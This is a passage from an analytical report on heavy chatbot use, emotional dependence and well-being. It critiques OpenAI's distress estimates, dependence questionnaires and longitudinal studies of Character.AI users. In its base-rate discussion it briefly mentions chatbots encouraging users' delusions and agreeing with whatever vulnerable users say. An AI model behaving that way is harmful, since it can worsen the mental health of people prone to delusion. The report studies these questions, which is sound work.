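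The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and some classifiers were too easily triggered. One counted "Thank you for being here" as affectionate language, though many people are polite to machines. The classifiers also covered only English. Raicu quotes an OpenAI statement that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, so English conversations may be increasingly unrepresentative of its users.

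The researchers also surveyed both groups through a pop-up and received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. The answers differed surprisingly little. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority in either group held these views. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, so people who used ChatGPT only on a phone never saw it, even though Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

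The conversations differed more than the survey answers did. Every classifier flagged its cue more often among power users, and some, including the one for pet names, did so more than twice as often. The researchers then took the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English and ranked them by how many of their conversations contained each cue. For most cues, most of these users showed the cue rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Among the top tenth, about 600 people, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

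The ranking shows that most heavy voice users rarely had emotional conversations, even though heavy users as a group had more of them than the controls. It does not show that the heaviest tenth of users were the emotional ones, because everyone in the ranking was already a power user and the researchers ordered them by emotional cues instead of by amount of use. They also made a separate ranking for each cue, so the 600 people at the top for pet names may not be the same 600 at the top for seeking support.

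Phang and colleagues point out a flaw in one way of scoring conversations. If a single flagged message marks the whole conversation as emotional, longer conversations have more chances of a false alarm. When a classifier wrongly flags a proportion *p* of messages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each message has a 1% chance of being marked wrongly, a conversation of 10 messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false mark, and one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't.

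To correct for conversation length, the researchers calculated how often a random draw of a fixed number of messages would include a flagged one. If a conversation has one flagged message out of 100 and the draw is 10 messages, the score falls from 1 to 0.1. When they applied this to the trial data, the general pattern remained, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's. In the platform study, the model instead judged each conversation as a whole. A long transcript still contains more material that might lead the model to answer yes, but the researchers do not report a correction for that.

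Some evidence suggests that the classifiers detect something real. Among about 400 survey respondents who held most of their conversations in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend also tended to show more emotional cues. But affection does not imply distress, and this part of the study did not measure whether anyone was worse off.

### OpenAI's estimates of weekly distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of users show possible signs of three problems in a given week. The last column below applies those rates to the 800 million weekly users that the company reported at the time.

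| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* says that "millions of people" each week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. On these figures, the number could be from 1.2 million, if the same people are in both groups, to 2.4 million, if the groups don't overlap. The suicide percentage for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the one for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

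For attachment, combining the two percentages with the mean of 25 messages a week gives about five flagged messages per flagged person. That person could be a light user who sent only those five messages during one bad evening, or someone who talks to ChatGPT all day and sent 2,000. OpenAI's post doesn't give the total number of messages these people sent, so we can't tell from it whether the distressed users are the heavy users.

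The estimates are also sensitive to error because the signs are rare. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. It would find 630 real cases and raise 999 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, but it doesn't give the error rates. Staff could estimate them by reading a sample of flagged conversations, though they could hardly replace the classifier. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it already has.

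OpenAI doesn't appear to have revised these percentages in 2026. They describe the users and models of October 2025, so they may not hold for today's 900 million users. OpenAI warned then that its methods would change and that later measurements might not be comparable.

A weekly share is also a poor guide to the number of people affected in a year. If the same 0.15% of users showed suicidal planning or intent every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, but if different users did so each week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. In a fixed population of 800 million, those shares are 1.2 million and 62 million people. The actual number must be between these, and OpenAI could narrow the range by reporting how many of one week's flagged users it had also flagged the week before.

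The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. They include someone who arrives in the middle of a manic episode and takes the chatbot's advice to call a doctor, as well as someone whose delusion the chatbot encouraged. They leave out a person who loses sleep and friends without mentioning it. The table has no category for depression without suicidal thoughts, though EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites an estimate that 23.4% of US adults had some mental illness in the past year.

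### The base-rate objection

One response to such numbers is that any product with a billion users will have many users in crisis. Masley (2025) made this argument in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, four months before OpenAI published its estimates. About 40 million people worldwide have bipolar disorder and 24 million have schizophrenia. Using studies of how often these patients have religious delusions, Masley guessed that up to 18 million people, or one in 444, are especially prone to such delusions. A billion weekly chatbot users would then include 2.25 million of these people. Masley assumed from a headline that 10,000 people believed a chatbot was God, compared that with the 2.25 million, and concluded that the reports were unsurprising.

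Masley admits these are very rough guesses, but OpenAI's estimates allow a somewhat better test. The 64 million people with either illness are 0.8% of the world's population. If ChatGPT's users are typical, about 6.4 million of its 800 million weekly users have one or the other. The 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would equal less than one-eleventh of that number, so existing illness could easily account for the whole figure.

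The suicide estimate gives a similar result. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A weekly share of 0.15% would match that rate if each of those people showed signs in conversations with ChatGPT in five or six weeks of the year. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT's users are worldwide and OpenAI's category includes intent as well as planning, but the estimate doesn't look extraordinary.

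The objection is therefore a good reply to anyone who quotes OpenAI's numbers as a count of people harmed by chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Someone with bipolar disorder may not have a manic episode in a given week, or may not describe it to a chatbot. Nobody knows how many of the 6.4 million we should expect to do both, so we can't say whether 560,000 is high or low.

The published figure is also too coarse to rule out serious harm. If ChatGPT caused 5% of the 560,000 weekly cases, removing those 28,000 would lower the share of users to 0.0665%, which still rounds to 0.07%. A high base rate gives a developer more reason to be careful, because if 2.25 million chatbot users are prone to religious delusions, a chatbot that agrees with whatever they say could make many of them worse.

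OpenAI could test part of Masley's argument with its own records. Reports of spiritual delusions seemed to surge in April and May 2025, and Masley notes that ChatGPT's user base roughly doubled around then. If the base rate of mental illness explains the surge, the number of cases should have roughly doubled while the share of users affected stayed the same. If that share rose after a model change, with much the same people using ChatGPT, existing illness would be a poor explanation. OpenAI could run one unchanged classifier over conversations from before and after each release and publish the results.

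### Other evidence on heavy and emotional use

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counts conversations. In a 2025 study, it classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, and companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. A four-hour conversation and a three-minute one each count once, so this gives Daniel's nights even less weight than counting messages would. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might undermine a user's own judgement. It found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300.

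That is 0.077% of conversations, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, which is a share of users. If the average Claude user had ten conversations a week, and each flagged conversation belonged to a different person, the share of users would be 0.77%. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm in what was said and did not confirm that harm followed.

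Surveys count people and can cover several chatbots at once. Pew surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* reports that 28% used chatbots at least daily, including 4% who used them "almost constantly". Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports that 16% used them several times a day or more. The 4% represents only about 58 teenagers, too few to support many conclusions about what they are like.

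Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. These figures are compatible with the 2% of ChatGPT messages that Gizmodo reported, because the survey counts any teenager who has ever asked a chatbot for comfort, even if only once, a year ago. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that what teenagers did with chatbots differed considerably according to how heavily they used them.

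OpenAI released its own figures on teenagers in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average and adds that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The article doesn't give the period that the 2% figure covers. If it covers a typical day, and the share is the full 2%, those teenagers would account for at least 3.6 minutes of a 15-minute average, or about a quarter of all teenage use. If it counts teenagers who had such a session at least once in a month, very few might have one on any given day. Either way, the figure would exclude a teenager who uses ChatGPT for five hours in half-hour sessions.

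The low average is consistent with Pew's 4%. Thirty half-minute chats add up to only 15 minutes but may well feel like constant use. OpenAI's records also can't include hours spent on other companies' products. Some of those hours go to companion apps, which offer conversation with invented characters. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, 13% of teenagers said they used AI companions daily. Late that year Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending it for them altogether. The limit suggests that some were exceeding two hours, but we can't infer from it how many.

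### What companies do not publish

OpenAI regularly releases usage data called Signals. Its global report gives each age group's share of messages and ranks countries by messages per person. *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* extends the series to June 2026, again using shares of messages. Because messages per person is a mean, a country where everyone uses ChatGPT a little could rank the same as a country with a few people like Daniel.

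No large chatbot company appears to have published how use is spread across all its users, for example the weekly minutes of the median user, the top 1% and the top 0.1%, or the share of people showing distress at each of those levels. Together, these figures would show whether distress rises with use. Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, but percentages for groups of thousands of people identify nobody. Phang and colleagues have already linked classifier results to individual accounts over three months without anyone reading the conversations, so OpenAI, at least, could produce these figures.

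## Telling dependent use from heavy use

Even if OpenAI published everyone's weekly minutes, the figures would not show which heavy users were dependent. A programmer might work with a chatbot for nine hours a day, more than twice as long as Daniel uses it, but close it after work, sleep well and forget about it at weekends. Researchers mostly rely on questionnaires to tell people like these two apart.

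### What the questionnaires measure

Yu, Chen and Yang published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024. It has 11 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so totals run from 11 to 44. Six statements concern lost control or harm: failing to cut down, losing sleep, putting off necessary tasks, losing interest in other activities, continuing despite problems, and hiding the extent of use. Three describe constantly thinking about the chatbot, opening it without meaning to, and spending more and more time on it. The other two cover feeling anxious or irritable without access, and turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

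Most people score low. Suh and colleagues report that the median in Yu's sample was 13, two points above the minimum, and that a fifth scored about 21 or more. Higher scores were associated with more depression and distress, so the scale probably measures something beyond frequent use.

But a total can hide what matters most. Suppose the programmer strongly agrees with four statements. She thinks about the chatbot constantly, opens it without meaning to, spends more and more time on it, and gets irritable when it fails before a deadline. The office worker who checks the tone of every message also strongly agrees with four: those on failing to cut down, anxiety without access, putting off tasks and relieving anxiety. If both strongly disagree with the other seven statements, each scores

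4 × 4 + 7 × 1 = 23.

Both are in the top fifth of Yu's sample, but only the office worker is a dependent user. Yu and colleagues based their scale on the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5-TR, the American psychiatric manual. That proposed diagnosis requires both five of nine symptoms and significant impairment or distress, but a simple total leaves out the second requirement.

The OpenAI–MIT trial paired Yu's scale with the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists designed to measure dependence on other people. Researchers adapt it by replacing the other person with a chatbot. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) used items such as "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" and one about unbearable emptiness when a chatbot distances itself. The programmer might agree with the first because the job requires a chatbot.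 The second is an odd question to ask about a product that answers at any hour. The office worker might score low on both, because he has no feelings for the chatbot and is only afraid of sounding rude.

Other questionnaires mix these problems together. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Four of the six that set out to study emotional dependence measured it with items about addictive or compulsive behaviour. One questionnaire gave a single score for difficulty stopping, seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend and preferring it for finding information. Another study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

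A scale's name may not be enough to identify it. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, lists two different instruments called the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) adapted Yu's version into Turkish in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*. But Yan found that researchers had yet to establish whether scores on such scales mean the same thing in different countries.

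Published rates vary widely because studies use many different instruments and cut-offs. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), a review, cites a study that classed 17% of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, and 24% a semester later. It also cites a survey of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates in which 33% showed addictive patterns. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* reports 38%, counting everyone with "at least mild" maladaptive use. A developer can compare one of these rates with another product's only if both come from the same questions and the same cut-off.

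### The dispute over "addiction"

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises chatbot addiction. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes gambling and gaming disorders, while the DSM-5-TR includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study.

Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) make the main case against the addiction label in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They describe the worry about ChatGPT as one of many "moral panics" over new technology, and note that at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction follow the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that researchers need convincing evidence of harmful consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning before calling a behaviour addictive. Dagnino and colleagues add that most scales assume problematic AI use resembles gambling or gaming.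 Researchers who ask only about symptoms of addiction are unlikely to discover that the problem is something else.

Before ChatGPT existed, Kardefelt-Winther, who studied internet use, cautioned against treating frequent use as a problem unless a person's control or functioning had suffered. In a 2017 article, he asked whether supposed internet addiction was better understood as a way of coping. The same question applies to Daniel, who may have been lonely before he started using a chatbot.

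By contrast, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) uses Reddit users' accounts to distinguish addictions to escapist role play, to artificial companions and to "epistemic rabbit holes". *Big tech, the state, or you?* (Stahl, Ali et al., 2026) treats the early evidence of addictive harm as strong enough to ask who should be held responsible for it.

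For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Difficulty with self-regulation was the most common broad theme, at about 39% of the posts they classified. About 13% concerned relapse, recovery and support. People who describe quitting and relapsing are describing impaired control, which is some of the evidence the critics ask for. But members of a forum about chatbot addiction usually consider themselves addicted before they post, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is.

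The critics seem right that heavy use alone doesn't justify the word "addiction", and the forum posts suggest that some people do lose control. It is harder to establish whether they are addicted in the strict sense. One sign would be wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which a single questionnaire can't reveal. A safety standard can be set without that diagnosis, because a developer can ask whether people are able to stop and what harm their use does them.

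Yan offers a useful way to organise those questions, though nobody has tested it as a model. It treats the kind of help people want from a chatbot, practical or emotional, separately from how well they control their use. The programmer and the office worker both want practical help, but only she controls her use. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a bereavement every evening for a month, then gradually stops, has used it for emotional support without losing control.

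### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent, and 74 agreed that they did. This group typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the other 216, and reported a larger increase in use over time. Typical session length did not clearly differ between the groups, but the researchers counted only differences larger than 0.7 SD, so they could have disregarded a modest one. Still, feeling dependent correlated more strongly with frequency of use (0.53) than with session length (0.17).

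Only five of the 74 reported uses related to companionship. As a group, the 74 agreed more strongly than the other respondents that they used chatbots to make life easier and improve their abilities. They were also somewhat less likely to disagree that they used them to manage their feelings.

These self-described dependent users scored surprisingly low on the existing questionnaires. At least half gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether they found their use difficult to control, and at least half did the same when asked whether they had tried and failed to cut down. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't match what young people experience as dependence.

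Another explanation is that many of the 74 meant "dependent" in its everyday sense. The survey included the example of people depending on glasses to see, to make the word sound less negative. Someone who relies on a chatbot but could stop tomorrow is not dependent in the sense that matters for the heavy-user standard.

Even so, some of them described a harm that the questionnaires barely measure. One participant, a programmer, had gone from writing code to reviewing what a chatbot wrote, and felt their own skills beginning to atrophy. Others doubted that they could manage without help. The programmer with the nine-hour day could lose her skills the same way while sleeping well and keeping full control of her use. Neither Yu's scale nor the Affective Dependence Scale would detect that loss, so a developer who wants to know whether heavy users are all right also has to test what they can still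 do unaided.

### Purpose and frequency a year later

Why people use a chatbot might be a better guide to dependence than how many hours they use it. Suh and colleagues examined this in a follow-up with volunteers from a 2024 experiment. For five weeks, one group had used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes, such as talking through personal struggles, while the other group had used AI as they normally would. At the end, everyone rated four motives for using AI: escape, social contact, entertainment and practical help. In August 2025, 114 of the 149 volunteers completed another survey about how often they used chatbots, what they used them for, and problematic use.

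People with stronger motives of any of the four kinds in 2024 tended to report more problematic use a year later. To find out why, the researchers estimated how much of each link emotional purpose explained and how much frequency explained. If strongly motivated people score higher mainly because they use chatbots to manage their feelings, most of the link should disappear among people whose emotional use is similar.

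| Motive in 2024 | Share of link through emotional purpose | Share of link through frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 52% | 17% |
| Social contact | 77% | 22% |
| Entertainment | 57% | 19% |
| Practical help | 94% | 39% |
| All four combined | 60% | 18% |

The percentages come from separate calculations, so they needn't add up to 100%. They are also unstable because the sample is so small, and Suh and colleagues use them only to rank the explanations. Emotional purpose ranked first for every motive. When the researchers considered all the explanations together, frequency still had a small link of its own.

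Only the motives came from the earlier survey. Participants reported their purposes, frequency and problematic use at the same time in 2025, so the data can't establish that emotional use leads to later problems. Some participants may have lost control first and then turned to the chatbot for comfort. The questions also overlap, since one sign of problematic use was turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The ranking didn't depend on that item alone, because emotional purpose still explained much of the link after the researchers removed the item.

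The original experiment gives another reason for caution. A year later, volunteers told to use chatbots emotionally averaged 1.68 on the five-point measure of problematic use, compared with 1.52 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten minutes a day for five weeks is little exposure, and a small study could miss a real effect. But emotional use could still be a sign of trouble rather than its cause.

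The sample also contained few people with serious problems, with only seven of the 114 averaging above the midpoint for problematic use. Of those who dropped out, 74% had reported a mental health condition at the start, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Loneliness and mental health at the start did not clearly predict problematic use, but Suh and colleagues rightly call this inconclusive because the group was so small. They had also left out Yu's statements on two of the clearest signs of dependence, distress without access and failed attempts to cut down, because similar questions appeared elsewhere in the survey.

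Most importantly for a standard based on hours, the study didn't measure hours. Its highest frequency category was "multiple times per day", which covers both Daniel and someone who asks three quick questions about dinner. A measure this crude can make the amount of use look less important than it is. The findings are a good reason to record purpose as well as time, but they don't show that time is irrelevant.

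Even so, an hours threshold would flag the programmer and miss the office worker. Milton and colleagues point out that some US state laws require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. Someone who opens a chatbot forty times a day for a minute each time would never see it. A developer could use hours to find people worth studying, then ask them about control, distress and how their use affects the rest of their lives.

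### Screening a million users

Suppose a developer builds a detector that flags probable dependent users from their conversations and patterns of use. It monitors 1,000,000 people, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are dependent. The rate is borrowed from OpenAI's estimate for signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is a different thing, but it gives a rough idea of how rare the problem might be. The detector catches 80% of dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

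- dependent users flagged: 0.80 × 1,500 = 1,200
- other users flagged: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985
- total flagged: 11,185

Of the 11,185 people the detector flags, 1,200, or about 11%, are dependent. It misses another 300 dependent users.

One remedy is to run a second check on everyone flagged. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, about 91% of the people flagged both times will be dependent. Another remedy is to screen only the heaviest 1% of users. Suppose those 10,000 people include half of all dependent users.

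| Method | Dependent users flagged | Others flagged | Share flagged correctly | Dependent users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone once | 1,200 | 9,985 | 11% | 300 |
| Add an independent second check | 960 | 100 | 91% | 540 |
| Screen only the heaviest 1% | 600 | 93 | 87% | 900 |

Both remedies reduce false alarms but miss more people who need help, and screening by hours misses the most. The figures are also optimistic. If both checks mistake constant work for compulsion, both will wrongly flag the programmer. If heavy users in general are easier to mistake for dependent ones, so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, the share of flags in the last row that are correct falls from 87% to 56%.

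How the developer should respond to a flag depends on how much harm the response would do if the flag were wrong. Asking 11,185 people whether they are happy with their use would slightly inconvenience most of them. Locking them all out would deprive 9,985 people of a product whose use they can control, and some of them may need it for work. It could also harm dependent users who are distressed without access. The developer needs stronger evidence, preferably from the users themselves, before doing anything more drastic than asking.

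Researchers have trouble finding enough dependent users to study. If 0.15% of users are dependent, a random sample would need about 67,000 people to include 100 of them. A study of a few hundred people therefore has to recruit dependent users deliberately, for example from clinics, support forums and the heaviest users. It should also compare questionnaire scores with clinical interviews to check whether high scorers have lost control of their use.

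Trials of treatments also need a control group. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* describes a six-month exercise programme for 30 at-risk students, after which 83% returned to normal levels of use. The programme may have helped, but people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway, because some were having an unusually bad month when they first answered. Without a comparison group of similar students who did not exercise, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the programme.

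## Following heavy chatbot users over months

If a user scores high on a questionnaire about chatbot dependence and is also unhappy, nobody can tell from the answers which came first. Researchers can get closer to knowing by questioning the same people again some months later.

### What a single survey leaves open

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Each person answered six questions about well-being, on a scale from 1 to 7, and seven about how intensely they used the chatbots. One of the seven asked how long they chatted each day. Most of the others were about attitudes and habits, such as whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared, so a high intensity score reflects attachment as well as hours.

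Well-being was 0.27 points higher for each standard deviation (SD) increase in intensity of use. But the 12% who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower than others who used it as intensely. When the researchers let this gap vary with intensity, it was 0.40 points at average intensity and 0.71 at one SD above average.

Companionship users reported about the same well-being however intensely they used chatbots. Among everyone else, well-being rose by 0.30 of a point per SD of intensity, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.31-point growth in the gap between the two groups. The gap clearly widened only when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose, not when they used people's descriptions of their chatbots or the chat histories that 237 participants donated.

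Zhang and colleagues give two possible explanations. People may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of each other, or those who already feel low may use chatbots more because they want company. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, which fits the idea that isolation comes first. The title of an article from Stanford's AI institute, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026), suggests the reverse, which a single survey can't establish. As Yan points out, participants' long experience with a platform does not make a study longitudinal. Half of these participants had used Character.AI for over a year, but nobody had measured their well-being when they started.

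### What a second survey adds

In a follow-up study, researchers can compare people who began with the same well-being but different amounts of use. This is an improvement, but researchers can still go wrong in three ways.

Earlier loneliness may still explain the result, because one survey answer is a rough measure of how lonely somebody is. Suppose Daniel, a heavy user, usually rates his loneliness 7 out of 10 and Ruth, a light user, usually rates hers 3, but both answer 5 in January because he has had a good week and she has had a bad one. By July, both are back to their usual levels. A researcher who matched them on their January answers would see the heavy user become lonelier and the light user less lonely, even if the chatbot had affected neither of them.

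Outside events can change both chatbot use and well-being. A man whose marriage ends in March may start spending his evenings with a chatbot in April and still be miserable in December. He might have been just as miserable without the chatbot.

The people who fare worst may also drop out. Suppose that after a year, 80 of 100 heavy users are unchanged and 20 have lost one SD of well-being, for an average loss of 0.2 SD. If 15 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80 ignore the second survey, the average loss among the remaining 65 is 5 ÷ 65, or less than 0.08 SD.

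### A year with Character.AI users

The same research group, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again after about a year. They measured engagement by intensity, use for companionship, and self-disclosure, meaning how comfortable people felt telling chatbots personal things. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots, and the researchers set those users' engagement in the second survey to zero.

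Heavier early use predicted heavier and more companion-like use later. For each extra SD of intensity at the start, people scored 0.43 SD higher on intensity a year later, 0.32 SD higher on companionship use and 0.28 SD higher on self-disclosure. Their odds of still using the chatbots were nearly twice as high. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Someone who starts with role play for fun may therefore come to see the chatbot as closer to a friend, and a developer who records people's purposes only at sign-up would miss the change.

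How intensely people used chatbots early on only partly predicted how intensely they used them later. Together with factors such as age and gender, early intensity explained less than a quarter of the variation in later intensity, so a list of today's heaviest users would be a poor guide to next year's.

The researchers divided the link between early engagement and later well-being into indirect and direct parts. The indirect part runs through later engagement. People who were heavily engaged early tended to stay engaged, and engaged people had lower well-being at the follow-up. Multiplying the sizes of these two associations gives the indirect part, which for intensity is 0.42 × (−0.08), or about −0.03 SD. The direct part is the link that remains. Both calculations adjust for well-being at the start.

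| Early engagement (1 SD more) | Direct link | Indirect link, all 439 | Indirect link, 331 continuing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, by stated purpose | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, by own description | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

None of the direct links clearly differed from zero. The indirect links did, except for companionship by stated purpose, but they were tiny.

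Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots displace human company. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Together, these two associations account for about −0.02 SD. The researchers write in their abstract that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between engagement and well-being, but their estimates don't support "mainly". For intensity, a link of −0.06 SD remained after they accounted for in-person time. That is more than twice the part explained by in-person time, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

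### Correcting for the people who did not return

Nearly 63% of the original participants never took the second survey. About 704 of these 743 people had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. That is less worrying than if they had refused to take the survey, but someone in crisis may well stop doing online surveys.

Heavier users were less likely to return for the second survey, and so were people with higher well-being. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. This difference may not mean that people became less satisfied, because the group that returned probably included a larger share of people who were unhappy to begin with.

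To correct for this, the researchers used a method devised by the economist James Heckman. They estimated each person's chance of returning from their first survey and from the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. Then they added a term called the inverse Mills ratio to each equation:

λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*).

Here Φ(*z*) is the person's estimated chance of returning, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. For someone with an 80% chance of returning, λ is 0.35, and for someone with a 20% chance it is 1.40. People who return despite a low estimated chance probably have some unmeasured reason, such as more free time, that may also affect their well-being. If it does, well-being will vary with λ among those who returned, and including λ in the equation should remove the distortion.

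In the well-being equation for intensity, the coefficient on λ was 0.01, so the method detected no distortion. But the method works well only if something affects whether people return without otherwise affecting their well-being. This study has to use the number of Prolific tasks, and people who do thousands of online tasks may spend more time alone at a computer, which could itself affect their well-being. The method also assumes that the unmeasured reasons for returning or dropping out follow a bell curve, which nobody can check for heavy users who got worse and then left the study.

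### Why both pathways remain associations

Later engagement, time spent in person and later well-being all come from the same follow-up survey. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month might stay at home, talk to chatbots more and report lower well-being. Enough people like that would produce both pathways Zhang and colleagues describe, even if chatbot use had no effect. The one-year study of problematic use by Suh and colleagues has a similar weakness.

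To address the timing, Zhang and colleagues simulated people's use at points between the two surveys by mixing their first and second measurements. Use was still linked to lower well-being in every version, but the link weakened as the mixture gave more weight to the first survey. This could mean that people use chatbots more when they feel low, or that recent use does more harm than use a year earlier. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations because it adds no information about what people did between the surveys.

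### Changes within a person

With three or more surveys, researchers can estimate each person's usual level of chatbot use and loneliness, then check whether Daniel becomes lonelier than usual after a period of using the chatbot more than usual. This comparison removes the effects of anything about Daniel that stays the same, such as his temperament, and avoids the false result in the example with Ruth, but it doesn't remove the effects of changes in his life, such as a divorce.

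Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 adults took part in at least one of the study's four surveys and 979 completed them all. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice about life decisions.

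Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and that increased use tended to precede greater isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not clearly predict feeling less connected.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is part of a person's more stable self-image, which we wouldn't expect chatbots to reshape. That is plausible, but the study measured isolation with a single question, and an effect that appears on one measure and not the other could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

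The researchers also asked about major life events, including moves, breakups and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, such events did not predict more chatbot use, which makes it less likely that these kinds of upheaval explain the results.

The Association for Psychological Science article also reports that even small increases in chatbot use affected loneliness. If so, the harm extends beyond heavy users. The article describes the effect on severely lonely people as unknown, and this group probably includes some of the people a heavy-user standard is meant to protect.

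Results from other panels are mixed. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) covers 3,533 Japanese adults over six months and models change over time. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier and to have lower well-being, but the researchers found no such pattern over the six months. Programming with ChatGPT was associated with falling well-being over that period. However, the researchers examined seven kinds of use, so one such result could easily be a false alarm.

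Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third, but they were also more anxious about socialising, and such anxiety predicted later loneliness. Students who already had plenty of support from other people were more likely to benefit, while those who had little showed no clear benefit. Hu's model doesn't separate changes within a student from lasting differences between students, so the problem in the example of Daniel and Ruth could apply here. The findings also concern feeling supported by a chatbot, which is different from using it heavily.

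### How much of this applies to the heaviest users

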